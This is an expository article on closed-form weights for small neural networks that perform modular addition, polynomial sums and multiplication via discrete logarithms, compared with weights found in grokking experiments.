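# Closed-form network solutions for modular multiplication, polynomials and many-term sums

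## How periodic weights add two numbers modulo p

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock, where p = 12, 9 + 5 gives 2. Modulo 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. The p possible remainders, or residues, run from 0 to p−1 and form a circle, since adding 1 to p−1 gives 0. Here p is prime unless stated otherwise.

Addition modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible input pairs, few enough to list in a table. That makes it a convenient test of whether a neural network has learned a rule or only stored examples. A researcher trains the network on some cells of the table and checks its answers on the rest. The training fraction is the share of all input pairs used for training.

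In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on half of the table for division modulo 97. Each residue was a separate symbol, so the input did not indicate that 13 comes after 12. The network answered nearly all its training pairs correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other pairs, it did hardly better than guessing for the first 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to match its training accuracy. Power and colleagues used the name grokking for this sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

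Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, reproduced grokking in a much simpler network and gave an explicit formula for weights that make the network add modulo p. Weights calculated from a formula, without training, are called a closed-form solution.

### The network and its weights

Gromov's network has two layers of weights and no biases (constants that many networks add to each unit's input). Each input number is encoded as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position, counting from 0. For p = 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). A hidden layer of N units lies between the input and the output, and N is called the hidden width.

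A one-hot vector picks a single weight out of a list of p weights. A hidden unit that receives n and m therefore just adds two numbers, u(n) + v(m), and squares the result. It passes the square on to all p outputs, multiplied by a separate weight w(q) for each output q. Output q of the whole network is the sum, over all hidden units, of

w(q) · (u(n) + v(m))²

and the network's answer is the q with the largest output.

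In Gromov's solution all three lists of weights trace cosine waves:

u(n) = cos(2πkn/p + φ₁)

v(m) = cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)

w(q) = cos(2πkq/p + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

Weights of this form are called periodic weights. The whole number k is the unit's frequency, the number of full cycles the wave makes as n runs once through all residues. Different units have different frequencies. A frequency of p−k gives the same wave as k with the sign of the phase reversed, so there are only (p−1)/2 distinct nonzero frequencies, or 48 for p = 97. The phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves sideways, and Gromov draws both at random for every unit. The output phase φ₃ must equal φ₁ + φ₂.

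### What one hidden unit produces

Squaring is useful because (u + v)² contains the product 2uv, and a product of two cosines contains the cosine of the sum of their angles. Once n and m have become angles on a circle, multiplying the cosines adds the angles. With A = 2πkn/p + φ₁ and B = 2πkm/p + φ₂, the square is

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only cos(A + B) depends on n and m through their sum alone. The other terms are by-products. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) attribute 2/5 of the varying output to the n + m wave and the remaining 3/5 to the n − m, 2n and 2m waves.

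The output weight then multiplies all this by another cosine, which splits each of the four waves into two and turns the constant 1 into a wave of its own. The result is nine waves, which Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, write out in full:

| Wave runs with | Strength | Phase left over |
|---|---|---|
| n + m − q | ½ | none |
| n + m + q | ½ | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| n − m − q | ½ | −2φ₂ |
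| n − m + q | ½ | 2φ₁ |
| 2n − q | ¼ | φ₁ − φ₂ |
| 2n + q | ¼ | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
| 2m − q | ¼ | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| 2m + q | ¼ | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| q alone | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ |

The useful term is the top row, ½ cos(2πk(n+m−q)/p). The inputs add a phase of φ₁ + φ₂ and the output weight subtracts φ₃, so the phases cancel when φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. All the other rows keep some phase. Within a single unit, the wave in the last row is twice as strong as the useful one.

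### Why the right answer survives the sum

At the correct output, q = n + m modulo p, the useful wave peaks in every unit, whatever its frequency. At a wrong output, its value varies with frequency, and the values largely cancel when summed. For example, if p = 5, n = 3 and m = 4, the correct output is 2 and the available frequencies are 1 and 2. Leaving out the common factor ½, the waves sum to 1 + 1 = 2 at q = 2, to 0.309 − 0.809 = −0.5 at q = 3, and also to −0.5 at the other three outputs. For any odd prime p, if each frequency occurs once, the sum is (p−1)/2 at the correct output and −½ at every other. A single frequency would separate the correct output from the others much less clearly. With p = 97 and k = 1, the wave is 1 at the correct output and 0.998 at the residues next to it, so even slight noise would hide the difference.

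The remaining eight waves have phases that vary randomly from unit to unit. At any given output some are positive and some negative, so they mostly cancel, an effect called random-phase cancellation. Their total grows only like √N, while the useful total at the correct output grows like N. The strengths in the table give a rough size for this noise. Half the sum of the squared strengths over the eight unwanted rows is 1 per unit, so the unwanted total is typically close to √N, compared with N/2 for the spike. With 500 units, these are about 22 and 250.

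*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) multiplies every weight by the cube root of 2/N so that the outputs have the right values, with a spike of height 1. Doshi and colleagues note that the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The solution is therefore approximate at any finite width, but it gives the correct answer for every pair once the spike is clearly larger than the noise. Gromov points out that the extra units in a wider network repeat the same frequencies with other phases, which improves the cancellation but adds no new features.

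*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network in which both inputs share one list of weights, which forces φ₁ = φ₂ and leaves the phases too little freedom. The rows for 2n − q and 2m − q then lose their phases too, and false spikes appear at q = 2n and q = 2m. Each is half as high as the true spike, matching the ratio of ¼ to ½ in the table. The network still answers correctly, but with a smaller margin.

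The phases do not have to be random either. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, constructed Fourier weights for the same squared network that solve modular addition with no error, using 8p hidden units (776 for p = 97).

### Comparing the formula with trained networks

A comparison with trained weights needs some number for how periodic a list of weights is. The Fourier transform breaks any list of p weights into waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. Let s_k be the share of the total squared strength that falls on frequency k. The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, is the sum of the squares of these shares:

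IPR = Σ s_k²

A pure cosine has all its strength at one frequency and scores 1. A list with its strength spread evenly over 48 frequencies scores 48 × (1/48)², or about 0.02. Both scores require counting k and p−k as one frequency. If they are counted separately, a pure cosine scores only ½. Researchers usually average the ratio over each unit's three lists of weights, and often over all units as well.

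When Gromov trained the squared network from random weights, the average IPR rose throughout training and climbed faster around the moment of grokking. The quantity φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃, which the formula sets to 0, clustered tightly around 0 in the trained units. Doshi and colleagues saw the same shift towards high IPR with 500 hidden units, p = 97 and a training fraction of one half. In Gromov's runs, however, the IPR levelled off below the value for the exact formula, so the trained weights were cosines with some irregularity.

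Mohamadi and colleagues are more doubtful, and remark in a footnote that gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution in their experience. The disagreement may partly be about how close a match has to be. Gromov reports that the trained phases are not independent random draws. Training adjusts them so that the unwanted waves cancel better, and trained networks reach perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does, so training should not be expected to reproduce the formula exactly. The general pattern, with one dominant frequency per unit and an output phase equal to the sum of the input phases, has held up well in later work. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found it in networks trained on addition modulo 113 with wrong labels on up to 80% of the training pairs and a different activation function from Gromov's. The raw networks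 had poor accuracy, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit, the same networks had almost perfect accuracy on unseen pairs.

This depends on having many units, though. Memana (2026) showed in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a network with one hidden unit, trained on the entire addition table, can end up with no wave. The unit may go dead, or stay active and memorise a single entry of the table.

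### What a formula offers beyond a lookup table

A much cruder way to add is to memorise each entry of the addition table with its own hidden unit. The unit for the pair (a, b) has input weight +1 for n = a and for m = b, and −1 for every other value. Its input is then 2 for (a, b), 0 if only one of the numbers matches, and −2 if neither does. If the unit passes on positive inputs and outputs 0 otherwise, it responds only to (a, b), and its output weights can select the answer for that pair. A network with one such unit for every input pair can store any table, but it requires p² hidden units. For p = 97 that is 9,409, whereas 776 suffice for exact addition with periodic weights.

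The figure of p² is a rough guide, not a strict minimum. Mohamadi and colleagues proved a related bound for a simplified model of early training, in which the network acts as a linear fit on features that stay fixed. In this model, fitting arbitrary target values at all outputs for the full table takes at least p²/3 units, roughly 3,100 for p = 97. Storing only the correct answers for part of a table can take far fewer units. The 500-unit networks of Doshi and colleagues fitted about 1,600 randomly labelled pairs and still generalised on the test pairs.

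A formula saves units, but the main reason to want one is that it uses the structure of addition. Gromov counts p to the power p² possible tables for two inputs, and no network could generalise on the overwhelming majority of them, because their entries follow no rule. A lookup table can reproduce these as well as it reproduces addition, so its existence is no evidence that addition has structure, and it cannot fill in a missing entry. The cosine weights work because residues lie on a circle and addition is rotation around it, so they give the right answer for every pair without storing any answers. Each step of the argument can also be checked to see whether it would still hold for an operation other than n + m.

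Early results for other operations were mixed. Gromov's network learned to multiply modulo p, but Gromov had no formula for the weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* later supplied one using discrete logarithms, which turn products into sums. On x³ + xy² + y, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation even with 95% of the table in the training set. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that even for addition, the fact that periodic features can represent the operation does not imply that training must discover them. For any other operation on residues, it is therefore an open question whether closed-form weights of this kind exist and whether training finds them.

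## Sums of relabelled inputs, such as n²+m² and (n+m)²

The cosine argument for addition never uses the fact that the numbers inside the cosines are n and m themselves. Gromov used this freedom to solve every task of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m) modulo p, where f₁ and f₂ can be any functions that turn one residue into another. The input weights become

u(n) = cos(2πk f₁(n)/p + φ₁)

v(m) = cos(2πk f₂(m)/p + φ₂)

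and the output weights w(q) stay as they were. The proof is the old one with f₁(n) written in place of n and f₂(m) in place of m. The spike moves to q = f₁(n) + f₂(m). The unwanted waves still cancel, because their random phases have nothing to do with the labels, so the network needs no more hidden units than it did for plain addition.

One-hot inputs make it possible to relabel numbers before adding them, because input n only selects entry n from a list of weights. That entry can hold any value, so the network can use n², or even a random label, in place of n with no extra computation. Two numbers can also share a label. A more rigid encoding removes the freedom to relabel. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, found that a network fed fixed points on a circle could not fit n² + m² even on its training pairs, but solved it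 once each number had a trainable label.

### The weights for n² + m²

Take p = 7. The squares of 0 to 6 are 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, and these are the labels. For n = 3 and m = 5 the labels are 2 and 4, so the spike appears at 6, which is correct, since 9 + 25 = 34 leaves remainder 6. A unit with frequency 1 and phase 0 has the input weights

1, 0.623, −0.901, −0.223, −0.223, −0.901, 0.623

These weights look like a single wave when plotted against n², but not when listed in the order n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The same is true for larger moduli, so a trained network's weights can look like noise when inspected in that order. For p = 97, such a list has its strength spread over nearly all frequencies and an inverse participation ratio of about 0.03, close to that of noise, even though the unit follows the formula exactly. The ratio is informative only after sorting the weights by label.

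Gromov reports 100% accuracy on n² + m² both for the formula and for a network trained with AdamW, a common optimiser. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. They took the Fourier transform of the weights in the embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, and in the map from the last hidden layer to the outputs. For n² + m², the embedding used all frequencies and the output map used only a few, as expected if the network relabels its inputs but not its outputs.

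The embedding also consisted mostly of cosines, with little sine, which the formula also explains. Since n and −n have the same square, they get the same weight, and a list with that symmetry contains no sine waves. Consistent with this, Furuta and colleagues found a stronger cosine bias for even exponents in nᵃ + mᵃ than for odd ones. With odd exponents, the embedding instead concentrated somewhat on fewer frequencies, which the formula does not obviously explain.

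### Relabelling the result

A function F applied after the addition, as in F(f₁(n) + f₂(m)), has to go into the output weights. If F is invertible, meaning that it never sends two residues to the same value, Gromov's corollary to the result above is

w(q) = cos(2πk F⁻¹(q)/p + φ₃)

Here F⁻¹(q) is the only residue that F maps to q. For instance, cubing modulo 5 fixes 0, 1 and 4 and swaps 2 and 3. For (n + m)³ with n = 3 and m = 4, the sum is 2 and its cube is 3. Output 3 has the wave that output 2 had in the addition network, so the spike appears at output 3.

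Squaring is not invertible because every nonzero square has two square roots, r and −r, and an output weight with a single cosine can encode only one of them. Suppose the weight for output 4 modulo 5 encodes the root 2. The network then answers correctly when n + m is 2, but when n + m is 3, whose square is also 4, no output has a spike and the answer depends on noise.

All p possible sums are equally common. The sum 0 is the only root of its square, and exactly half of the other p−1 sums coincide with the chosen roots. The share of correct answers is therefore (p + 1)/(2p), or 50.5% for p = 97, consistent with the roughly 51% that Gromov gives for this formula. Gromov's general rule is that accuracy falls to roughly 100%/b when F⁻¹ has b branches, that is, b residues to choose from.

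Powers show how common the problem is. The number of roots of a nonzero a-th power modulo p is the greatest common divisor of a and p−1. With p = 97, p−1 is 96, and the same count gives:

| Task modulo 97 | Roots of each nonzero value | Accuracy with one root per output |
|---|---|---|
| (n + m)² | 2 | 50.5% |
| (n + m)³ | 3 | 34.0% |
| (n + m)⁴ | 4 | 25.8% |
| (n + m)⁵ | 1 | 100% |
| (n + m)⁶ | 6 | 17.5% |
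| (n + m)⁷ | 1 | 100% |

Trained networks show no such pattern. Furuta and colleagues' transformers generalised on all six tasks after training on 30% of the table. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* likewise gives a closed form only for an invertible outer function, yet its trained networks had perfect test accuracy on (5n³ + 2m⁴)² modulo 97, whose outer function is again a square.

Gromov's pictures of the network for (n + m)² plot the value of one output q over the grid of all pairs (n, m). The pairs whose sum equals a given square root r of q modulo p lie on two diagonal lines, n + m = r and n + m = r + p. The formula produces two bright lines, while the trained network produces four, so the trained output responds to both square roots. The hidden units look the same as for plain addition, so whatever makes the trained network respond to both roots must be in its output weights.

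### A formula for both branches

Neither Gromov nor *Grokking Modular Polynomials* provides weights for the case of several branches, but they can be derived in one step from the fact that the output layer is linear: adding two lists of output weights adds the two outputs. Instead of choosing one root, the output weight can include the cosines for all of them:

w(q) = Σ cos(2πkr/p + φ₃), summed over every r with F(r) = q

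Let A(r) be the plain addition network's value at output r. With the new weights, output q has the value Σ A(r), over the same residues r. Only the A(r) where r equals the actual sum contains a spike. F maps that r to exactly one q, so the spike appears only at the correct output. An output that is not a value of F, such as a non-square, gets weights of 0 and stays at 0.

In the example with p = 5, n = 3 and m = 4, the sum is 2 and the correct answer is 4. With each frequency used once, the useful waves of the addition network came to 2 at r = 2 and −0.5 at the other four residues. Output 4 now adds the values at r = 2 and r = 3, which gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Output 1 adds those at r = 1 and r = 4, which gives −1. Output 0 gets −0.5, and outputs 2 and 3 get 0. If m were 0 instead, the sum would be 3 and output 4 would still get 1.5, whereas the single-root formula would fail.

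For squares, the two cosines combine into

w(q) = 2 cos φ₃ · cos(2πkr/p)

which is the same for r and −r, so there is no longer any need to choose a root. It also predicts the four lines in the trained network. It does not follow that training arrives at these particular weights, only that a network of this shape can produce the pattern Gromov observed.

Each additional root adds its own set of unwanted waves, nearly independent of the others, so for b roots the noise is about √(bN), while the spike remains close to N/2. With 500 units, the spike is about 250, and the noise is about 32 for two roots, compared with 22 for addition. Matching addition's spike-to-noise ratio takes roughly b times as many units. Since the spike grows faster than the noise as the network widens, accuracy reaches 100% at sufficient width. The construction fails completely only if F is constant, because all p waves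 then go to one output and cancel. An F that is almost constant still works in principle but requires a very wide network.

### The separable form

All the tasks so far fit one pattern, which *Grokking Modular Polynomials* writes as

h(g₁(n) + g₂(m))

The separable form h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)) relabels each input, adds the labels in a cyclic group, where they add like hours on a clock with p hours, and relabels the result. The functions g₁, g₂ and h can be any lists of p labels, not just polynomials. With the sum over roots, h no longer has to be invertible. Examples include subtraction (g₂(m) = −m), 2n + 3m and (4n + m²)³.

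The form still covers very few of the possible tables. There are p³ᵖ ways to fill three lists of p labels, which for p = 97 is 97²⁹¹, compared with 97⁹⁴⁰⁹ possible tables. Since 291 labels determine all 9,409 entries of a separable table, a training set with 30% of the entries (about 2,800) should in principle contain more than enough information to recover the labels and fill in the rest.

A network can still fail to learn a task from data that contain enough information to determine it. The task 2n + m has a formula as simple as that for n + m, but the transformers of Furuta and colleagues reached only 3.1% accuracy on it from 30% of the table and needed half the table to generalise. One possible reason is that these transformers use the same embedding for both inputs, with no marker for position, whereas Gromov's network has a separate list for each. That cannot be the whole explanation,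 because n² + m and n³ + 2m also treat the two inputs differently, and the transformers generalised on both from 30%. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* nevertheless conjectures that the separable form distinguishes the tasks that standard training can learn.

That conjecture is meaningful only if the size of the clock is limited. On a clock with p² hours, the labels n and pm give every pair (n, m) a different sum, so h could be a lookup table that assigns any answer to any pair, and every table would be separable.

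### The Kolmogorov-Arnold version

Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, arrived at nearly the same form by starting from the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, which states that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of a single variable and addition. In their notation, an operation on x₁ and x₂ becomes ψ(λ₁φ(x₁) + λ₂φ(x₂)), where φ turns a number into a short vector, λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed coefficients, and ψ turns the summed vector into the answer. If the order of the inputs does not matter, both coefficients can be 1 and vectors of length 3 are enough.

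Using vectors makes this form much less restrictive than a single sum on a clock. Park and colleagues give the example of multiplication, with φ(x) = (x, x²). Adding the vectors for x₁ and x₂ gives u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁² + x₂², and the product is (u² − v)/2. The same two sums also give x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², as (u² + v)/2. But on that polynomial, their transformers generalised only when the training set contained 9,000 of the 9,409 pairs, and stopped at about 97% accuracy with 8,000. Kolmogorov-Arnold representations exist for both easy and hard operations, so their existence cannot explain the difference in difficulty. That difference might instead depend on whether the operation can be computed from one sum in one small cyclic group.

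Park and colleagues applied the form to a transformer, matching φ to its embedding layer, the addition to its middle layers (the decoder block) and ψ to its final classifier. If the match is right, operations that differ only in their labels should be able to share the middle layers. To test this, they trained a transformer on x₁ + x₂ modulo 97, froze its decoder block, and trained only a new embedding and classifier on another operation, using 5,000 pairs. For (x₁ + x₂)², the average number of steps to grokking fell from 28,459 to 2,635. For (x₁ + x₂)³, a transformer trained from scratch was still at 77% at the 100,000-step limit, while the one with the frozen block needed 479 steps. The figures vary a lot between runs (the spread around 2,635 is 4,666), and the abstract of the journal version, *Acceleration of grokking in learning arithmetic operations*, gives a more cautious estimate of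 the speed-up from transfer, almost five times.

Furuta and colleagues had less success with a similar experiment. They trained a transformer on addition and froze its inner layers. It then generalised on (n + m)², but it did not generalise on (n + m)³ at any training fraction up to 90%. The results may differ because Furuta and colleagues retrained a linear output layer, which has to build each relabelled answer from the few frequencies that the addition network happened to keep. Park and colleagues used a classifier with hidden layers, which can first compute the sum and then relabel it. If this explains the difference, Park and colleagues' result supports the idea that addition is a reusable middle step, but it is weaker evidence about whether a linear output layer can do the relabelling.

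## Multiplication: discrete logarithms turn products into sums

For a network that receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, multiplying nonzero residues modulo p is the same task as adding modulo p−1. Power and colleagues pointed this out in 2022. Renaming the symbols in the right way turns the multiplication table into the addition table, and division into subtraction. Their transformers needed about the same amount of training data for x/y as for x − y. The comparison was slightly inexact because both tasks used the modulus 97, whereas the renaming pairs division modulo 97 with subtraction modulo 96.

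Gromov had no formula for nm, but the weights for f₁(n) + f₂(m) already multiply any two nonzero residues if f₁ and f₂ are both the discrete logarithm and p−1 replaces p. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives these weights explicitly and adds a hidden unit for 0, the one residue they don't cover.

### Primitive roots and discrete logarithms

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again. Every nonzero residue appears exactly once before the cycle repeats. A number g with this property is called a primitive root. The powers of 2 repeat after 1, 2, 4 and never reach the other three nonzero residues, so 2 is not a primitive root modulo 7. Every prime has at least one primitive root, and 97 has 32 of them, the smallest being 5.

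The discrete logarithm, or log, of a nonzero residue is the exponent r for which gʳ equals that residue modulo p. With p = 7 and g = 3, the logs of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Exponents matter only modulo p−1, which is 6 here, because 3⁶ equals 1 modulo 7.

Multiplying two powers of g adds their exponents. For example, the logs of 4 and 5 are also 4 and 5, so the log of their product is 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with log 3 is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 20 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. The nonzero residues therefore form a circle under multiplication, just as all residues do under addition. This circle has p−1 positions instead of p, the numbers are in a different order, and multiplying by a number rotates the circle by that number's log.

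A different primitive root gives different logs, but any primitive root works equally well in what follows. With g = 5, for example, every log modulo 7 is 5 times the old one, taken modulo 6. A wave that was regular in the old order is still regular in the new one, and only its frequency changes.

### The weights for products

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* treats the slightly more general task nᵃmᵇ, where a and b are fixed exponents. Plain multiplication has a = b = 1. For nonzero n, m and q, the weights of a hidden unit with frequency k are, up to a common scale factor,

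u(n) = cos(2πk · a log n/(p−1) + φ₁)

v(m) = cos(2πk · b log m/(p−1) + φ₂)

w(q) = cos(2πk · log q/(p−1) + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

The derivation is the same as for addition, with logs in place of numbers. The phases cancel in only one wave:

½ cos(2πk(a log n + b log m − log q)/(p−1))

Since a log n is the log of nᵃ, the bracket is the log of nᵃmᵇ minus the log of q. This difference is 0 modulo p−1 exactly when q = nᵃmᵇ, and at that output the wave peaks in every unit. The other eight waves mostly cancel as before, so the spike is again about N/2 before scaling and the noise is about √N.

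For p = 7, a unit with frequency 1 and phase 0 has these weights:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log n | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| u(n) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The weights jump up and down from left to right, but in discrete-log order they follow a single smooth cycle: 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5.

For the product 4 · 5, the available frequencies are 1, 2 and 3. Using each frequency once and leaving out the factor ½, the useful waves sum to 3 at output 6, to 0 at outputs 3 and 5, and to −1 at outputs 1, 2 and 4. For addition modulo an odd prime, all wrong outputs had the same value, −½. Here they differ because p−1 is even, so the highest frequency, (p−1)/2, gives a wave that alternates between +1 and −1 from one log to the next. That wave adds 1 at even distances from the correct log and subtracts 1 at odd distances. This hardly affects the margin.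 For p = 97, the sum is 48 at the correct output and 0 or −1 at the wrong ones.

### The residue without a logarithm

No power of g is 0, so 0 has no log. Assigning it a value mod p−1 would not work either. Zero times anything is 0, but adding different logs to that value would give different sums mod p−1, each of which is already the log of a nonzero number.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* therefore reserves one of the N hidden units for zeros. This unit has weight 1 for the inputs n = 0 and m = 0 and for the output q = 0, and its other weights are 0. The remaining N−1 units hold the cosines and have weight 0 for those inputs and that output.

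If neither factor is 0, the special unit is inactive, output 0 is exactly 0, and the cosine units produce a spike at the correct product. If exactly one factor is 0, the special unit sends 1² = 1 to output 0. The cosine units still respond to the nonzero factor, but every wave they produce has a random phase, so the other outputs contain only noise. If both factors are 0, the cosine units are inactive and the special unit sends (1 + 1)² = 4 to output 0. The appendix mistakenly gives 1 for this case too, but the error does not change the answer.

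A misprint in the scale factor would make the network fail when exactly one factor is zero. The paper gives the scale of every cosine weight as (2/(N−1))^(−1/3). But the derivation in its appendix multiplies the sum over units by 2/(N−1), and each useful wave is a product of three weights, so each weight must contribute (2/(N−1))^(+1/3). The sign of the exponent makes no difference when both factors are nonzero, because a common scale does not change which output is largest. It matters when a factor is zero because the special unit's weights stay at 1 while the others are scaled. For N = 500, the noise at the other outputs is typically about 0.04 with the exponent +1/3, far below the 1 at output 0, but about 2,400 with −1/3. For p = 97, the network would then give the wrong answer for all 192 pairs with exactly one zero, about 2% of the table.

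Complex numbers handle zero more neatly. An appendix to *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution that places each nonzero residue on a circle in the complex plane, at the angle given by its discrete logarithm, and 0 at the centre. Multiplying two points on the circle adds their angles, and multiplying any point by the centre gives the centre, so zero needs no special rule until the result is decoded.

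### Division and composite moduli

Division subtracts logs, so it is the formula with b = −1. In the example modulo 7, the logs of 4 and 5 are also 4 and 5, so dividing 4 by 5 gives a log of 4 − 5 = −1, or 5 modulo 6. The number with log 5 is 5. As a check, 5 · 5 = 25, which leaves remainder 4. Exponents work modulo p−1, so dividing by m is the same as multiplying by m to the power p−2. Division therefore belongs to the family nᵃmᵇ even if the exponents must be positive. Since m cannot be 0, the table for p = 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 pairs, slightly fewer than for multiplication.

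This construction requires p to be prime, unlike the one for addition. *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) calls a residue a unit if it has an inverse, which happens exactly when it shares no factor with the modulus, and a zero divisor otherwise. Modulo a prime, 0 is the only residue that is not a unit, but a composite modulus has others. Modulo 9, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 7 and 5, so these six residues have logs, but 3 and 6 do not. Products involving 3 or 6 also depend on the other factor (3 · 2 = 6, 3 · 4 = 3 and 3 · 3 = 0), so one extra hidden unit that always gives the answer 0 cannot reproduce them.

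For many composite moduli, even the units have no logs. Modulo 12, the units are 1, 5, 7 and 11, and each of them squares to 1, so doubling its log would have to give 0 on the clock. Only 0 and the halfway point double to 0, which is too few positions for four numbers. *Properties of the Digital Root and its Extension to Rational Numbers* (2021) cites the general rule that the units form a single cycle only if the modulus is 1, 2, 4, a power of an odd prime, or twice such a power.

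### Why the formula does not help to compute logarithms

Discrete logarithms matter in cryptography. In the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two people agree publicly on p and g, each chooses a secret exponent, and each sends the other g raised to that exponent. Anyone able to compute discrete logarithms could recover the secret exponents. In *Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication*, Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024) call computing them a famous hard problem.

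The multiplication network does not make discrete logarithms easier to compute, because setting its weights requires the log of every residue. For p = 97, listing the powers of g takes 95 multiplications. Primes in practical use have hundreds of digits, so the list would be too long to write down, and producing it would take as many steps as trying every exponent in turn. The network also has a separate input for each residue, so it could not be built at that size. Training avoids having to supply the logs by hand, but the training set must then contain examples with every residue, which is also impossible for a large prime.

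### Ordinary order and log order in trained networks

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports a squared network with 500 hidden units that grokked nm modulo 97 after training on half the table. To compare its weights with the formula, the paper drops the entries for 0 and sorts the rest by discrete logarithm before measuring the inverse participation ratio. The average ratio rose throughout training, and by the end most trained units were clearly periodic in log order.

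Furuta and colleagues got very different results from one-layer transformers trained on 30% of the table. They took the Fourier transform with the numbers in ordinary order (0, 1, 2 and so on). The addition transformer relied on a few frequencies, but the multiplication transformer used all of them about equally, in both the embedding and the output map, with more cosine than sine. They concluded that multiplication needs its own kind of representation and did not try to derive the algorithm.

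A flat spectrum is what the log formula predicts. Consider the complex wave

χ(n) = exp(2πik log n/(p−1))

This wave is a character, meaning that it turns the group operation into multiplication of complex numbers: χ(nm) = χ(n)χ(m). Its strength at an ordinary frequency j is the size of the sum of χ(n) · exp(−2πijn/p) over all nonzero n. Now write n as s/j. Dividing by j only reorders the nonzero residues, so s also runs through all of them, and the sum becomes

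χ(1/j) · Σ χ(s) exp(−2πis/p)

The factor χ(1/j) has size 1 and the rest does not depend on j, so every nonzero ordinary frequency has exactly the same strength. A single peak in log order therefore becomes a flat spectrum in ordinary order. A real cosine with a single phase deviates from this, but an embedding has many dimensions with different phases, and their deviations tend to average out.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, measured both spectra in the same network. The task was multiplication modulo 113 without zeros, which gives 112² = 12,544 pairs. A one-layer transformer trained on 30% of them fitted its training data by about epoch 500 (one epoch is one pass through the training set) and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then analysed the embedding in ordinary order and in the order of logs to base 3:

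| Measure | Ordinary order | Log order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a unit's energy at its strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if one dominates. A key frequency is one with more than five times the median strength. If the four key frequencies were equally strong and the other 52 absent, the Gini coefficient would be 0.93, so the trained embedding still has a fair amount of strength in the other frequencies. Nguyen also reports inverse participation ratios of 52.7 and 4.1. The ratio defined earlier cannot exceed 1, so these figures must follow another convention, probably its reciprocal, which is roughly the number of frequencies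 that share the strength.

Nguyen computes the ordinary-order transform in this comparison with a period of 112, the number of residues in the task, but addition modulo 113 has a period of 113. The figure of 0.071 therefore comes from a slightly different spectrum than the one for addition. The conclusion still holds, because the calculation above predicts a flat spectrum for the correct period too.

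Furuta and colleagues missed the structure because they analysed the weights in ordinary order. Nguyen says the same of *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, but that paper had sorted the weights by log two years earlier. Nguyen also describes its formula as dense, which is true only in the sense that different units have different frequencies. Nguyen adds a direct comparison of the two orders, and evidence that a transformer with a standard activation function also learns to use logs, with a handful of frequencies instead of all of them.

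The four key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. The last is the alternating wave, which is +1 at even logs and −1 at odd ones. The squares are the numbers with even logs, so this wave distinguishes them from non-squares. Nguyen exaggerates somewhat in writing that with four frequencies no wrong answer comes close to the correct one's score. If the four were equally strong, the correct answer would score 4 and the best wrong ones, 9 times or one ninth of the correct answer, would score 3.13. This gap is still enough for perfect accuracy, and Nguyen's transformer reached 100% on the test pairs.

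These frequencies may also explain the cosine bias that Furuta and colleagues saw. The log of −1 is (p−1)/2, half a turn of the circle. A wave with an even frequency in log order therefore has the same value at n and −n, so in ordinary order it consists of cosines alone, like the weights for n². A wave with an odd frequency has opposite values at n and −n and consists of sines alone. Three of Nguyen's four frequencies are even. If the transformers of Furuta and colleagues also relied mostly on even frequencies, they would show a cosine bias. They would still need some odd frequencies, because waves with even frequencies have the same value at an answer and its negative. Whether training favours even frequencies is an open question, since this evidence comes from only one network.

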